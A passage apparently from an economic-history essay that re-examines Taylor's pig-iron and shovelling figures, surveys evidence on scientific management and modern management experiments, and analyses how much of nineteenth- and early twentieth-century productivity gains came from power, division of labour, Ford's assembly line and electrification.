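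Taylor offered sceptics some arithmetic. Loading 47.5 long tons in a ten-hour day meant moving 106,400 pounds, or about 1,156 pigs, at one pig every 31 seconds. If a man carried a load for 42 per cent of those 600 minutes, he had 252 minutes of carrying time, or 0.22 minutes for each pig. The piles were 36 feet from the car on average, and a man walked a foot in 0.006 minutes, so carrying a pig to the car also took 0.22 minutes.

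The agreement doesn't show that 42 per cent is the limit of anyone's endurance, because the time under load follows from the number of pigs, the distance and the walking speed. Most of Schmidt's "rest" was also spent walking back for the next pig. The walk back took about as long as the walk to the car, so 1,156 round trips took roughly 500 minutes and left 100 minutes of the day for lifting and dropping the pigs and for sitting down. Taylor said that many of the men ran on the plank, which would have saved them a little time.

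### What the engineers recorded

In the 1960s the management historian Charles Wrege tried to find out what had become of Schmidt. He and Amedeo Perroni found Schmidt's real name, Henry Noll, and the original report on the pig-iron work, which two young engineers, James Gillespie and Hartley Wolle, had finished in June 1899. Wrege and Perroni published their findings in 1974 as *Taylor's Pig Tale*. Harada's *テイラーの「銑鉄運搬作業実験」について* ("On Taylor's pig-iron handling experiment", 1977) goes through them in detail.

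Some of the discrepancies hardly matter. The engineers had about 10,000 tons to deal with, not 80,000, and the price of iron rose clearly only in 1899, after the war had ended. Taylor's starting point was sound, since the company's records for early March give 12.8 tons a man. The engineers' figures for the following weeks are more revealing:

| 1899 | Who was loading | Long tons per man per day |
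|---|---|---|
| 1–18 March | Company average, on day pay | 12.8 |
| 11 March | Twelve men chosen at random from one gang, with the engineers watching | 23.8 |
| 13 March | Ten of the gang's best men, at top speed for 14 minutes | 69, if they could have kept it up for ten hours |
| 30 March | Five volunteers on piece rates | about 32 |
| 31 March | Three of the same volunteers, each with his own car | 45.75, 38 and 33.5 |
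| 1–15 June | Three regular men, on average | 55.1, 49.9 and 45.9 |

On 11 March the men loaded nearly twice the usual amount with no piece rate, no training and no special selection, although they came from a gang of mostly large, strong men. The engineers had made one small improvement, a metal fitting that let one man quickly hook the plank to the side of the car, but it seems unlikely to have nearly doubled output. More likely, the men had been working slowly and sped up because somebody was watching, which supports what Taylor said about soldiering. It also means much of the gap between 12.5 and 47.5 tons did not come from a science of loading iron.

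The target came from the sprint on 13 March, when ten men loaded 16 tons in 14 minutes and finished exhausted. Gillespie and Wolle concluded from this, and from watching individuals, that a first-class man at full speed could load 7.5 tons an hour, or 75 tons in a ten-hour day. They took off 40 per cent for rest and unavoidable delay, which left 45 tons.

Harada points out that the sprint works out at 68.6 tons a day, not 75, so a 40 per cent deduction would have given a target of 41 tons. The size of the deduction matters even more than the starting figure. ExplorePAHistory's short biography, *Henry Noll (1871-1925)*, calls the 40 per cent arbitrary and unexplained. Sanford Thompson had allowed about 27 per cent when he timed men digging earth. Applied to the 75-ton figure, his allowance would have given a target of 55 tons, and an allowance of half the day would have given 37.5. The calculation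 does not use Barth's percentages.

Taylor then fixed the pay at 3.75 cents a ton. At that rate a man had to load almost 31 tons a day, about 2.4 times the existing average, to earn his old wage of $1.15. The engineers chose ten men to start on piece rates, but all ten refused and the company sacked them. For more than a week the engineers had nobody to observe. Then seven men from another gang volunteered, and five turned up. They loaded about 32 tons each, earned $1.19 and looked tired, and only three came back the next day.

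Normally eight to twelve men worked on each car, two of them inside it stacking the iron. Three men couldn't work that way, so the engineers gave each man his own car. Noll loaded 45.75 tons that day. The other two could not keep going, and by the afternoon Noll was the only man left in the piece-rate gang. Two brothers who seemed strong enough joined on 1 April but left a week later because they could not earn a fair day's wage. An assistant quoted by ExplorePAHistory wrote that most men "break down after two or three days".

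Recruiting did not become easy until mid-May. Gillespie and Wolle thought the men's attitude had changed because anyone who was hurt or worn out could now do light work until he was fit to load iron again. The arrangement was sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with Taylor's claim that the daily task never overtaxed a man who suited the job.

The daily figures for the first half of June allow a direct check of Taylor's statement that Schmidt practically never fell short of 47.5 tons. Henry Noll, the man Taylor called Schmidt, worked 11 of the 13 working days and reached 47.5 tons on five of them. His daily loads ranged from 30.7 to 68.3 tons, and he averaged 45.9, which earned him about $1.72 a day. Simon Conrad did considerably better, working all 13 days, reaching 47.5 tons on 12 of them and averaging 55.1.

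A few men did load about four times the old average for at least two weeks. Taylor invented much of the rest of his story. The engineers' report contains nothing about scientific selection, and Noll volunteered and happened to last. Taylor also described the ideal pig-iron handler as too stupid to understand the word "percentage", but Noll could read and write and served in the volunteer fire company.

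Wrege and Hodgetts (2000), in *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations*, went back to the primary sources and concluded that Taylor's pig-iron story was erroneous. Wrege (1998), in *Letter to the Editor*, argues that Taylor's associate Morris Cooke, a former newspaper reporter, wrote most of *The Principles of Scientific Management* and embellished the story from Taylor's talks. If so, Cooke shares responsibility for the embellishments with Taylor, who published the book under his own name.

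Harada is less troubled by this than Wrege and Perroni. He thinks the engineers' report and Taylor's story agree on the main point, that management got far more work out of the labourers for a smaller increase in pay. That seems right for Noll, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary gang's output would rise.

### One man in eight

Taylor admitted that only about one man in eight in the gang was physically capable of loading 47.5 tons a day, and that the other seven could not have done it "with the very best of intentions". His famous comparison is therefore between the average output of the whole gang and the output of its strongest members.

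A rough sum shows how much difference this makes. Suppose one man in eight loads 47.5 tons, and the other seven load 23.8 tons, as the twelve men picked at random did while the engineers watched. The average is then:

(47.5 + 7 × 23.8) ÷ 8 = 26.8 tons

This is a little over twice the old figure, whereas Taylor reported nearly four times. The calculation may overstate the gain, since the twelve men might not have kept up their pace for months, but it may also understate it, because piece rates might have got more out of the seven.

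Taylor would have replied that choosing the right men was one of his four principles, so the gain from selection belonged to his system. That was true for Bethlehem, which needed fewer men to load its iron and, he said, found other jobs for nearly all the rest. But employers across a country can't all gain this way, as they can by copying a good shovel, because only some of them can hire the strongest eighth of the workforce. The benefit to the country depends on whether the other seven in every eight men produce more in their new jobs than they did loading iron, and Taylor gave no figures for that.

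The rest of the increase is hard to attribute to any one change, because within three weeks Gillespie and Wolle had improved the plank, started paying by the ton, replaced most of the men and given each man his own car. The separate cars kept the men out of each other's way and made it possible to pay each man for what he carried. Harada reports Wrege and Perroni's complaint that Taylor never mentioned the benefit of the new plank fitting, which would have helped every man in the gang, including the seven in eight whom Taylor considered physically unable to keep up the pace.

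### The shovelling table

Taylor's work on shovelling had a better claim to be a useful discovery. Labourers at Bethlehem owned their shovels, and a man might use the same one for every material. A shovelful weighed about 30 pounds with iron ore but less than 4 pounds with rice coal, which is small and slippery. Taylor's staff paid two or three good shovellers extra to try different loads for several weeks, and found that they moved the most in a day with about 21 pounds on the shovel. The company then stocked eight to ten kinds of shovel, including small ones for ore and large ones for ash.

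It also opened an office to direct the labourers, who worked across a yard about two miles long. Clerks planned each man's work in advance and moved the men around with maps, messengers and a telephone. Every morning a labourer collected two slips of paper. One told him which tools to fetch and where to start, and the other gave his results for the day before. A yellow slip meant that he had fallen short, and a man who received too many of them lost his place in the gang. Taylor gave these results for the third year:

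| | Old plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| Yard labourers | 400 to 600 | about 140 |
| Long tons per man per day | 16 | 59 |
| Earnings per man per day | $1.15 | $1.88 |
| Cost of handling a ton | 7.2 cents | 3.3 cents |

Taylor knew readers would wonder whether such an elaborate organisation paid for itself, so he told them that the 3.3 cents included the cost of the office and tool room and the wages of the superintendents, foremen, clerks and time-study men.

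Taylor's figure for the cost of handling a ton can't be right. A man who earns $1.88 for moving 59 tons costs 3.19 cents a ton in wages alone, which leaves about a tenth of a cent for everybody else. An earlier version of the table, in *Shop Management*, leaves even less, because Taylor gave the average there as 57 tons a man, which raises wages to 3.30 cents a ton. He also reported that 924,040 tons were handled that year for $30,797.78. At 57 tons and $1.88 a day, the labourers' wages account for about $30,480 of this, leaving about $320 for everybody else.

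The remaining $320 would not quite have paid one labourer for a 300-day year at the old wage of $1.15 a day. If the true average was 59 tons, the remainder is about $1,350, enough for about four labourers. Neither sum could have supported the staff Taylor described. In the earlier table he labelled the cost as the men's piecework wages plus incidental day labour, and that description fits the numbers much better.

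The plan may well still have saved money. Taylor put the year's saving at $36,417.69. If the company employed ten extra clerks, teachers and tool-room men at $3 a day (an invented figure) for 300 days, they would cost $9,000. That would raise the cost of a ton to 4.3 cents and reduce the saving by a quarter. About forty such people would eliminate the saving.

Counting these ten people also changes the productivity figure. The labourers needed about 16,200 working days to move the year's tonnage, and the staff would add another 3,000. Output per person would then be 48 tons a day, three times the old figure instead of 3.6 times. (The comparison is slightly unfair to Taylor, because the old 16 tons leaves out the foremen of the time.)

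Those 16,200 days are also far fewer than 140 men would work in a year; they equal about 54 men working 300 days each. The table evidently covers only the yard work that Taylor had already put on piece rates, and he said the whole yard changed over only later. His staff may have started with the jobs that were easiest to measure or had the most room for improvement.

Selection affected these results too. Taylor set the tasks for first-class men, as he usually did, and called those who remained the finest body of picked labourers he had ever seen. He acknowledged that "inferior workmen" had lost their jobs to make room for these men, but said labour was so scarce that none of those dismissed was out of work for more than a day or two.

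One of Taylor's anecdotes comes closer to a fair test, because the men stayed the same and only the organisation changed. At Bethlehem each ore shoveller unloaded his own car for 3.2 cents a ton. A steelworks in Pittsburgh offered 4.9 cents for unloading the same ore from the same kind of car, and most of the men left. About six weeks later most were back. One explained to him that in Pittsburgh ten men had shared a car, that some of them did almost nothing, and that he had ended up with less money than before.

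The incentives make this believable. If ten men share the pay equally, a man who shovels an extra ton earns about half a cent for it, whereas he earned 3.2 cents when paid individually at Bethlehem. To earn $1.85 at Bethlehem, he had to unload about 58 tons. If he earned less than that in Pittsburgh at the higher rate, he was unloading fewer than 38 tons, at least a third less. This suggests that individual pay accounted for much of the increase in output that Taylor credited to the science of shovelling. However, Taylor is the only source for this account, and he reported the shoveller's conversation as freely as he had reported Schmidt's.

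### Nearly 200 businesses

Bethlehem was a single works, and Taylor was there to push his system through. Nelson looked at what happened elsewhere. Taylor's immediate associates introduced scientific management in nearly 200 American businesses between 1901 and 1915, about 80 per cent of them factories. The factories ranged from large modern plants, such as the Pullman and Remington Typewriter works, to small and technically primitive ones.

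The consultants spent most of their time on machines, tools, materials, schedules, the routes that parts took through the factory, and cost records. At the Franklin Automobile Company and several textile mills they did almost nothing but improve scheduling and routing. In a third of the factories their presence caused so much controversy that they never did time or motion studies. Nelson estimates that at least half the employees of the industrial firms were essentially onlookers. Such a worker might wait less often for materials or have a less powerful foreman, but he did his job as he had before.

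Few of the firms appointed Taylor's functional foremen, and even fewer tried to replace the expertise of skilled workers with a management system. Nelson concludes that improvements in production and costs came overwhelmingly from removing delays and bottlenecks, better communication, and new or wider incentive pay, and that new ways of doing the work itself contributed little.

A factory can raise output a good deal by reducing the time workers lose between tasks, even if nobody works faster. Taylor often saw machinists stop their machines, look for the foreman to ask what to do next, and then search the shop for the job or a missing tool. Suppose a machinist spends six hours of a ten-hour day cutting metal and four hours waiting or searching. If the planning office halves the lost time, he cuts for eight hours and produces a third more, at the same speed and by the same method.

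Nelson's findings also make it hard to believe Taylor's claim that output per man doubled on average. If consultants reached only the workers who supplied half of a factory's labour hours, and those workers doubled their output per hour, the factory could make the same goods with 25 per cent fewer hours in total. Its labour productivity would rise by 33 per cent. Fewer delays might have helped the other workers too, making the rise larger, but their output per hour would have to increase a great deal to bring it to 100 per cent.

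No measured average exists to replace Taylor's. Nelson says no systematic accounting is possible, so his ranking of the causes is a historian's judgement from the surviving records. Most executives said they were satisfied with the engineers, but that is weak evidence of how much output rose. The firms were also not a random sample. An ordinary firm might have gained less, because most of these firms either had to move large quantities of material between many workstations, and so had a lot of delay to remove, or had managers who were already keen on reform.

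Some firms certainly gained nothing. In *Shop Management*, Taylor wrote that probably a majority of attempts to radically reorganise manufacturing companies lost money and ended with the firm returning to roughly its old arrangements. He blamed employers who underestimated the time and expense. He thought a full reorganisation took three or four years, and Nelson notes that few later consultants dared to ask a client for that long. They had to show results quickly and usually had to work with the client's existing machinery and buildings.

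The services that firms bought as scientific management changed over time. Harrington Emerson, who had made the million-dollars-a-day estimate at the railroad hearings, had more than 200 clients between 1907 and 1925, and his staff spent most of their time on time studies and incentive wages. Charles Bedaux, a French immigrant who built up another large consultancy, promised to save each client more money than he charged. By the 1920s, many firms that claimed to practise scientific management used time studies and bonuses but not much of the planning, whereas Taylor's associates had often introduced the planning without much time study or incentive pay. An average effect for "scientific management" across the whole period would therefore mix two rather different sets of methods.

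### Later tests of better management

None of this evidence shows what the same firms would have produced without the consultants. A firm that hires a consultant may also be buying new machines, replacing its managers or enjoying a boom. Economists have since addressed this problem by comparing firms that received help with similar firms that did not.

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert, Mahajan and colleagues, 2013) reports the cleanest test, which randomly assigned large cotton-weaving plants at 17 textile firms near Mumbai, India, to a treatment or control group. Consultants spent a month in every plant diagnosing problems and recommending changes. They stayed another four months only in the treatment plants, to help put the changes into practice.

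The consultants recommended 38 practices, such as recording and analysing quality defects, maintaining looms on a schedule, keeping track of yarn and spare parts, and rewarding good performance. Treatment plants increased the share of these practices they used by about 38 percentage points, and control plants by about 12. Productivity in the treatment plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year relative to the controls. This figure measures output against labour and capital together, so it isn't quite the same as output per hour.

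Random assignment makes it very likely that the consultants caused the improvement. But the sample is small, and all the firms had agreed to take part. They were also badly run at the start, with many of the same faults engineers had complained about in American factories in the 1880s. This makes them comparable to Taylor's clients, but a poor guide to what a well-run factory could gain.

The experiment tested the part of Taylor's programme that he shared with the wider movement for systematic management: records, maintenance, control of materials, and some incentives. It did not test whether an engineer with a stopwatch could find a better way to mend a broken thread, or whether a weaver should have a daily task. Nelson found that most of Taylor's associates did similar work, and the experiment supports his view that a factory can gain substantially from it.

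Bloom and his colleagues returned about nine years after the experiment and reported in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) that the treatment plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, but were still well ahead of the control plants. Directors and managers commonly said they had dropped practices because of staff turnover and lack of time. Taylor had worried about this too, and warned employers against abandoning a reorganisation halfway.

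*The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) examines effects over a longer period, using a programme that the United States ran in Italy between 1952 and 1958 as part of its post-war aid. Some Italian firms sent managers to learn how American companies worked, and others received advanced American machines. An unexpected budget cut shrank the area the programme covered, so Giorcelli could compare firms that took part with similar firms that had been eligible until the cut.

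Firms that sent managers on the trips had higher sales, employment and productivity for at least fifteen years. Firms that received only machines also improved, but the benefit did not last as long. The managers brought home a mixture of American methods from the 1950s, including planning, production control, marketing and personnel practices. Taylor's followers had promoted the first two, but the last two owed little to him. The study is therefore strong evidence that management practices can be worth copying, but much weaker evidence for any one of Taylor's techniques.

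Training Within Industry, a US government programme for war producers in the Second World War, dealt more closely with the details of the job. It taught supervisors in short courses. In one, they learned to break a job into steps and teach them to a new worker in order. In another, they listed every detail of a job, questioned whether each was necessary, and then tried to eliminate, combine, rearrange or simplify them, a procedure similar to Gilbreth's. A third course covered relations between supervisors and workers.

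*The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2022) uses records on all 11,575 firms that applied for the training to compare those that received it with those that did not. Trained firms performed better for years after the war, and some of the benefit spread to companies in their supply chains. Because every firm in the comparison had applied, enthusiasm for better management can't easily explain the difference.

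The result supports Taylor's belief that someone should study a job in detail and teach the best method found. But here the supervisor studied the job, usually one he already knew well, and he learned to consult the workers who did it. No separate planning office wrote the instructions, and the courses did not depend on a standard time or a bonus for meeting it. The training in human relations may also have produced part of the gain.

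The Indian figure of 17 per cent and Taylor's fourfold increases measure different things. Taylor reported output per man on a single heavy job, after he had replaced most of the men, and he left nearly all the staff who made it possible out of the calculation. Bloom and his colleagues measured whole plants, where looms set much of the pace and the workforce stayed largely the same. Their results are a better guide than Taylor's work with Henry Noll to what better organisation could do for an entire factory.

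## How much of the gain came from machines, and how much from reorganising work?

Factories often bought machines and divided up the work around the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. *“Automation” of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2019) quotes an example that Carroll Wright, the US Commissioner of Labor, gave in 1886. One man with ordinary hand tools turned and fitted one musket stock in a ten-hour day. Three men who used specialised machines and divided up the work turned and fitted 125 to 150. That is 40 to 50 times as many per man, but Wright couldn't say how many they would have made by dividing up the work with only hand tools.

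### Matching hand work with machine work

In 1894 Congress asked Wright to investigate how machinery affected labour and costs. It wanted the facts soon, because the men who knew the old methods were dying out. His staff took five years and published *Hand and Machine Labor* in 1899, in two volumes of almost 1,600 pages. The report covers 672 products and services, 626 of them manufactured goods. For each, it compares an establishment using traditional hand methods with another using the most modern machine methods.

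Wright's agents defined the products narrowly (one was a batch of four-inch triangular saw files with a particular taper), so that both establishments made the same thing. They listed every task in order, with the tools, the source of power, the workers and the time taken, and scaled the times to the same quantity of goods. Then they numbered the machine tasks and wrote next to each hand task the numbers of the machine tasks that did the equivalent work.

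Wright thought there was too much detail to calculate overall results, and for about a century historians used the report mainly for anecdotes. In *Digitizing Carroll D. Wright's “Hand and Machine Labor” Study*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023) describe how they made the data usable. They used the agents' numbering to group tasks into blocks that start with the same materials and end with the same half-finished product under both methods. They could then compare, for instance, two hand tasks with the single machine task that replaced them.

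The agents deliberately looked for the most advanced factories rather than a representative sample. Where a hand trade had died out, they relied on old records. Only about a quarter of the hand records date from the 1890s, and one goes back to 1813. So the gap between hand and machine methods in the study is probably wider than it was in the average industry.

### A hundred pairs of shoes

*Hand and Machine Labor* compares a shoemaker of 1863 with a factory of 1895. *Time and Labor Costs in Manufacturing 100 Pairs of Shoes, 1923* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1924) reprints the full table, from which these tasks come:

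| Task, for 100 pairs of men's laced shoes | Shoemaker, 1863 | Factory, 1895 | Power in the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring feet, cutting patterns and fitting lasts | 91 h 40 min | – | – |
| Making waxed thread | 33 h 20 min | – | – |
| Cutting out the quarters (sides and back) | 16 h 40 min | 4 h 35 min | Hand |
| Sewing the vamps (fronts) to the quarters | 133 h 20 min | 7 h 44 min | Steam |
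| Sewing on the outsoles | 200 h | 5 h 15 min | Steam |
| Tying the cut parts in bunches | – | 1 h 19 min | Hand |
| Firing the boiler | – | 40 min | Hand |
| All tasks | 1,831 h 40 min | 236 h 6 min | |

The shoemaker did all 72 tasks himself and would have needed 183 ten-hour days to make the 100 pairs. In the factory, 371 people did 173 tasks, 80 of which used steam power. The factory needed 87 per cent less labour than the shoemaker to make the same number of pairs.

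Steam power made sewing much faster, and the two sewing jobs in the table account for a fifth of all the hours saved. But the factory's cutters used knives, cutting boards and patterns, as the shoemaker had, and still cut out the quarters in 73 per cent less time. They did little else all day, and they were working on an order of 1,500 pairs in standard sizes. The shoemaker cut the leather for one customer's pair and then moved on to the next task.

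Standard sizes also did away with measuring feet and carving lasts, the wooden forms on which a shoemaker builds a shoe. The factory bought its lasts from specialist suppliers, whose labour is missing from the 236 hours, but this hardly matters because the factory could use each last for thousands of pairs. A bigger problem is that customers no longer got shoes made to fit their own feet, so part of the saving came from changing the product, even though the agents tried hard to compare similar shoes.

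Across all the manufactured goods, Atack and colleagues found that only about 4 per cent of hand tasks disappeared, while a third of the machine tasks were new. Some of the new tasks involved running the steam engine, but more involved supervising, inspecting and packing, which a factory needed because no single worker was responsible for the finished article. Most of the new tasks were short, and together they took about 16 per cent of the factories' labour time. Wright's staff counted these hours, whereas Taylor left most of his clerks and foremen out of his shovelling figures.

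Nearly all the machine records date from 1894 to 1898, when Taylor had only just begun to present his ideas to other engineers, so these factories had divided up their work without scientific management. The study can show how much was gained from the division of labour, but not how much timing workers and setting them daily tasks added.

### How much was due to steam and water power?

With the new tasks included, the factories made a product in about a seventh of the time it took by hand. In *'Mechanization Takes Command'*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2020) estimated that the blocks of work common to both methods took about 85 per cent less time on average in the factories. The published version, *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022), leaves out products whose hand makers already used some power. In this sample, a block took 82.8 per cent less time than by hand.

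The three economists call a block mechanised if the factory used steam or water power anywhere in it. By this measure, the factories had mechanised 55 per cent of the blocks, or just under half if new tasks are included. The rest of the work had also become much faster, so power could not explain the whole gain.

To estimate its share, they compared powered and unpowered work on the same product. In simplified form, their equation is:

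ln(machine time ÷ hand time) = product effect + λ × M

M is 1 if the block used power and 0 if it did not. The product effect covers everything that sped up all the work on that product equally, such as a larger factory. The equation uses logarithms because savings multiply. For example, halving the time for a job twice leaves a quarter of the original time.

They estimated λ at −1.037. Since e to the power of −1.037 is about 0.35, a powered block took about 35 per cent of the time it would have taken if it had improved only as much as unpowered work on the same product. The average logarithm of the time ratio was −1.761, which corresponds to the 17.2 per cent. The share due to power is therefore:

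(0.552 × 1.037) ÷ 1.761 = 32.5 per cent

Converted back from logarithms, this means that power alone would have cut the average time to 56 per cent of the hand time, and everything else alone to 30 per cent. Together they would have cut it to about 17 per cent (0.56 × 0.30 ≈ 0.17).

The comparison may overstate how effective power would have been in a typical task, because a sensible owner would have bought machines first for the tasks where he expected them to save the most time. Atack and his co-authors corrected for this using the task descriptions, nearly all of which begin with an activity such as "cutting" or "marking". They asked an expert on the history of technology to sort these words, without consulting the study, by whether anyone could have mechanised the activity by 1900. The expert put cutting, sewing and conveying in the feasible group, and overseeing, finishing and marking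 in the other. The economists then used only the differences in power use that this sorting predicted, which should not depend on what a particular owner expected to save. The share due to power fell to 23.5 per cent.

This correction is quite uncertain, as the 95 per cent confidence interval for λ corresponds to a share of about 13 to 34 per cent. In the 2020 version, which used a different rating of the words, the correction raised the share from 20–28 per cent to 30–33 per cent. Cutting and sewing are also repetitive, and a worker who does nothing else will get faster at them even without a machine, so the corrected figure may still count some of the benefit of specialisation as an effect of power.

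However, the method counts only the time saved in the powered block. A steam-driven sewing machine can stitch so many shoes that it becomes worth employing someone just to cut out quarters. The calculation would attribute the cutter's extra speed to "everything else", even though his specialised job existed partly because of the machine. Power may therefore have contributed more than these estimates suggest, once such indirect effects are included.

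### What accounts for the rest?

"Everything else" includes much more than reorganisation. An unpowered task might still have used a better hand tool or a machine that the worker drove with his foot. To look further into it, Atack and colleagues replaced the separate effect for each product with one for each narrow industry. This let them include differences between the hand and machine establishments, for a slightly smaller sample:

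| | Share of the gain (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Steam and water power | 34.6 |
| Division of labour | 16.3 |
| Age of the hand record | 9.5 |
| Shorter working day | 2.6 |
| Large-scale production | 2.4 |
| Difference in quality | 0.5 |
| Unexplained | 34.1 |

They measured the division of labour by the number of tasks in making the product and the fraction of those tasks that the average worker did. The division of labour accounts for almost half as much of the gain as power does. The age of the hand record matters because a hand shop of the 1860s probably worked less efficiently than one of the 1890s.

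These shares are only correlations. A factory that divided its work finely may also have had better managers or better materials, and a third of the gain remains unexplained. The economists also think that better transport encouraged the division of labour, since a factory that could sell to distant customers had enough work to keep specialists busy. (In *De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2023), they find that powered machinery also reduced the skill required.)

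The evidence supports the authors' judgement that power was probably the largest single cause but directly accounted for less than half of the gain. The case for the division of labour as a cause is plausible but weaker.

### The assembly line at Highland Park

Henry Ford's factory at Highland Park, near Detroit, had power, specialised machines and a fine division of labour before it had a moving assembly line. It opened in 1910 and made only one basic car, the Model T. In 1913 Ford's engineers began to change how workers assembled the parts, and they recorded the results in enough detail to separate some of the causes of the gain in productivity.

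They started that spring with the magneto, which supplied the electricity for the engine's spark. Ford (1922) gives the times in his memoir *My Life and Work*:

| Change | Labour time per magneto |
|---|---|
| One man assembles the whole magneto | about 20 min |
| 29 men each do one operation | 13 min 10 s |
| Engineers raise the line by eight inches | 7 min |
| Engineers adjust the speed of the moving line | 5 min |

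At first the men pushed the magnetos along to each other by hand, so the first saving, about a third of the time, did not need a powered conveyor. The largest proportional saving came with a higher line, which spared the men from stooping, much as Gilbreth had done for bricklayers by raising their bricks and mortar. In the last step, the time fell from seven minutes to five after the engineers had added a chain to move the work.

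The changes took about a year, which gave the men time to practise. Ford also introduced his five-dollar day in January 1914, which may have made them more willing to keep up. So the gain listed in the table for each change probably includes some gains from other causes.

The engineers then turned to the chassis. Under the old system, the chassis stayed in one place while men brought parts to it and fitted them, and the best average was 12 hours 28 minutes of labour. In the first experiment, a rope and windlass pulled the chassis along a 250-foot path while six assemblers walked beside it and picked up parts from piles along the way. Assembly took 5 hours 50 minutes of labour. By the spring of 1914, a chain moved the chassis at waist height past workers who each had a smaller part of the job, and the time had fallen to 1 hour 33 minutes.

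The rope experiment cut assembly time by more than half even though the same few men stayed with the chassis from beginning to end, so much of the old 12 hours must have gone on fetching parts and getting in each other's way. Ford credits the later savings to both the height of the line and the further division of the work, but his figures do not separate the two effects.

All of this depended on parts that fitted. An assembler who has to file a part cannot finish on time, and everybody further down the line has to wait. Womack, Jones and Roos (1990), in *The Machine That Changed the World*, argue that interchangeable parts that were easy to attach mattered more to mass production than the moving line did. They report that in 1908 the average Ford assembler worked for 514 minutes before repeating an operation. By August 1913, just before Ford introduced the moving chassis line, this had fallen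 to 2.3 minutes. The line reduced it further to 1.19 minutes, so most of the division of labour came before the line.

The famous chassis figures also cover only a small part of the work of building a car. Ford had about 13,000 employees in 1914 and made roughly a quarter of a million cars. If each employee worked 300 eight-hour days, a car took about 125 hours of labour. The chassis line saved about 11 hours, which alone would have cut the total by only about 8 per cent. The lines for engines, axles and magnetos saved several more hours. But much of the labour went into making the parts, for which Ford relied on machine tools, each built for a single operation and arranged in the order they were used.

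### Did Ford learn from Taylor?

Charles Sorensen, one of the managers who developed the line, insisted in his memoir *My Forty Years with Ford* (1956) that nobody in charge at Ford had known Taylor's theories. Taylor, who spoke to Detroit manufacturers in 1914 and, like Sorensen, had a reputation to protect, thought that several of them had introduced scientific management without the help of experts.

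Ford's engineers timed jobs, divided them into small operations and left the assemblers almost no say in the method. Historians who stress this see Highland Park as scientific management on a larger scale. *From the American System to Mass Production* (Hounshell, 1984) instead emphasises that Taylor generally took the equipment as he found it and tried to make the worker more efficient, while Ford's engineers tried to replace the worker's effort with machinery. For example, they would probably have installed a conveyor to move the pig iron that Taylor's labourers carried by hand.

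Ford also had little need for Taylor's incentives. The chain set the pace on a moving line, so Ford could pay by the day and still know how much work he would get.

Hounshell's distinction seems right about where Taylor and Ford put their effort, although Taylor had spent 26 years improving machine tools and Ford's engineers studied motions. Nobody has shown that Ford's staff followed Taylor's system, and by 1913 time study was so widely discussed among engineers that they could have picked it up without reading him.

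### Why electric motors took so long to pay off

In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long shafts beneath the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shafts down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows under the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was in use. Owners often built factories with several storeys because long shafts wasted power through friction.

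Electric motors could remove these restrictions, but factory owners were slow to adopt them. Power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, yet in 1899 motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. They reached about half only around 1920. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) used this history to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the 1980s. Economists now compare AI with electrification in the same way.

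Drawing on Warren Devine's history of factory power, *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), David argues that owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, build light single-storey factories, install overhead cranes where the belts had been, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

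An owner with a sound building and a working steam engine had good reason to wait. A new layout required a new factory, electricity was expensive at first, and few engineers or architects knew how to design for it. Many firms rebuilt in the 1920s. Manufacturing productivity, measured against labour and capital together, grew by well under 1 per cent a year between 1909 and 1919, and by about 5 per cent a year in the following decade. David found that the spread of electric motors was statistically associated with about half of this acceleration.

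Highland Park fits the account only partly. Ford later wrote that electric power had made it possible to arrange machinery in the order of the work. But in 1913 electric motors still drove many of his machines through overhead shafts, and his engineers had arranged them in sequence anyway. Tall buildings could also suit work done in sequence. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a typical shoe factory of the early 1920s cut the upper leather on the top floor and sent the work down, department by department, to the packers on the ground floor. Individual motors made a good layout easier, but owners could do a fair amount to improve their layouts without them.

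At one shoe factory, the labour time for 100 pairs fell by 25 per cent between 1916 and 1923. The Bureau attributed the saving to better machinery and better organisation, without separating the two. Wright had the same difficulty with his musket stocks, and it also affects David's account of the 1920s. Firms were then adopting motors, assembly lines, new machine tools and new management methods all at once, so an industry with many new motors probably had many other improvements too.

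David later gave more weight to the labour market. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (2003), he and Gavin Wright pointed out that wages had risen sharply and mass immigration had ended by the 1920s. Employers could no longer count on cheap labour, which gave them a strong reason to redesign their factories then.

Other economists doubt that electricity was so important. If it had raised productivity in the way David described, other industrial countries should have seen similar gains. *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general boost to productivity as electric power spread. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019) made new estimates of US productivity growth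 from 1899 to 1941. It found that the growth came from many different innovations across the economy, and it rejected the idea that one dominant technology such as electricity had caused it.

These results weaken the evidence for a long delay across the whole economy. If many unrelated improvements produced the growth of the 1920s, the timing of that growth is poor evidence of how long factories needed to learn to use motors. The results do not refute David's explanation of why an individual owner might wait to rebuild.

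## Who received the gains, and why did workers resist?

Even allowing generously for Taylor's exaggerations, some workers produced far more than before. Their share of the extra value depended partly on the pay plan. Taylor thought a daily task was useless unless workers were paid well for completing it and lost out if they failed, so he and Gantt designed plans under which a worker's pay dropped sharply if he fell just short.

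### Falling just short

Machinists at Midvale used to earn 50 cents for each standard steel forging they turned, and each man finished four or five a day. In 1884 Taylor timed the parts of the job, decided that a man could turn ten a day, and brought in a "differential" piece rate. A man who turned ten now got 35 cents for each, and a man who turned fewer got 25 cents.

| Forgings a day | Pay at the old rate | Pay at the differential rate |
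|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.50 | $1.25 |
| 8 | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| 9 | $4.50 | $2.25 |
| 10 | $5.00 | $3.50 |

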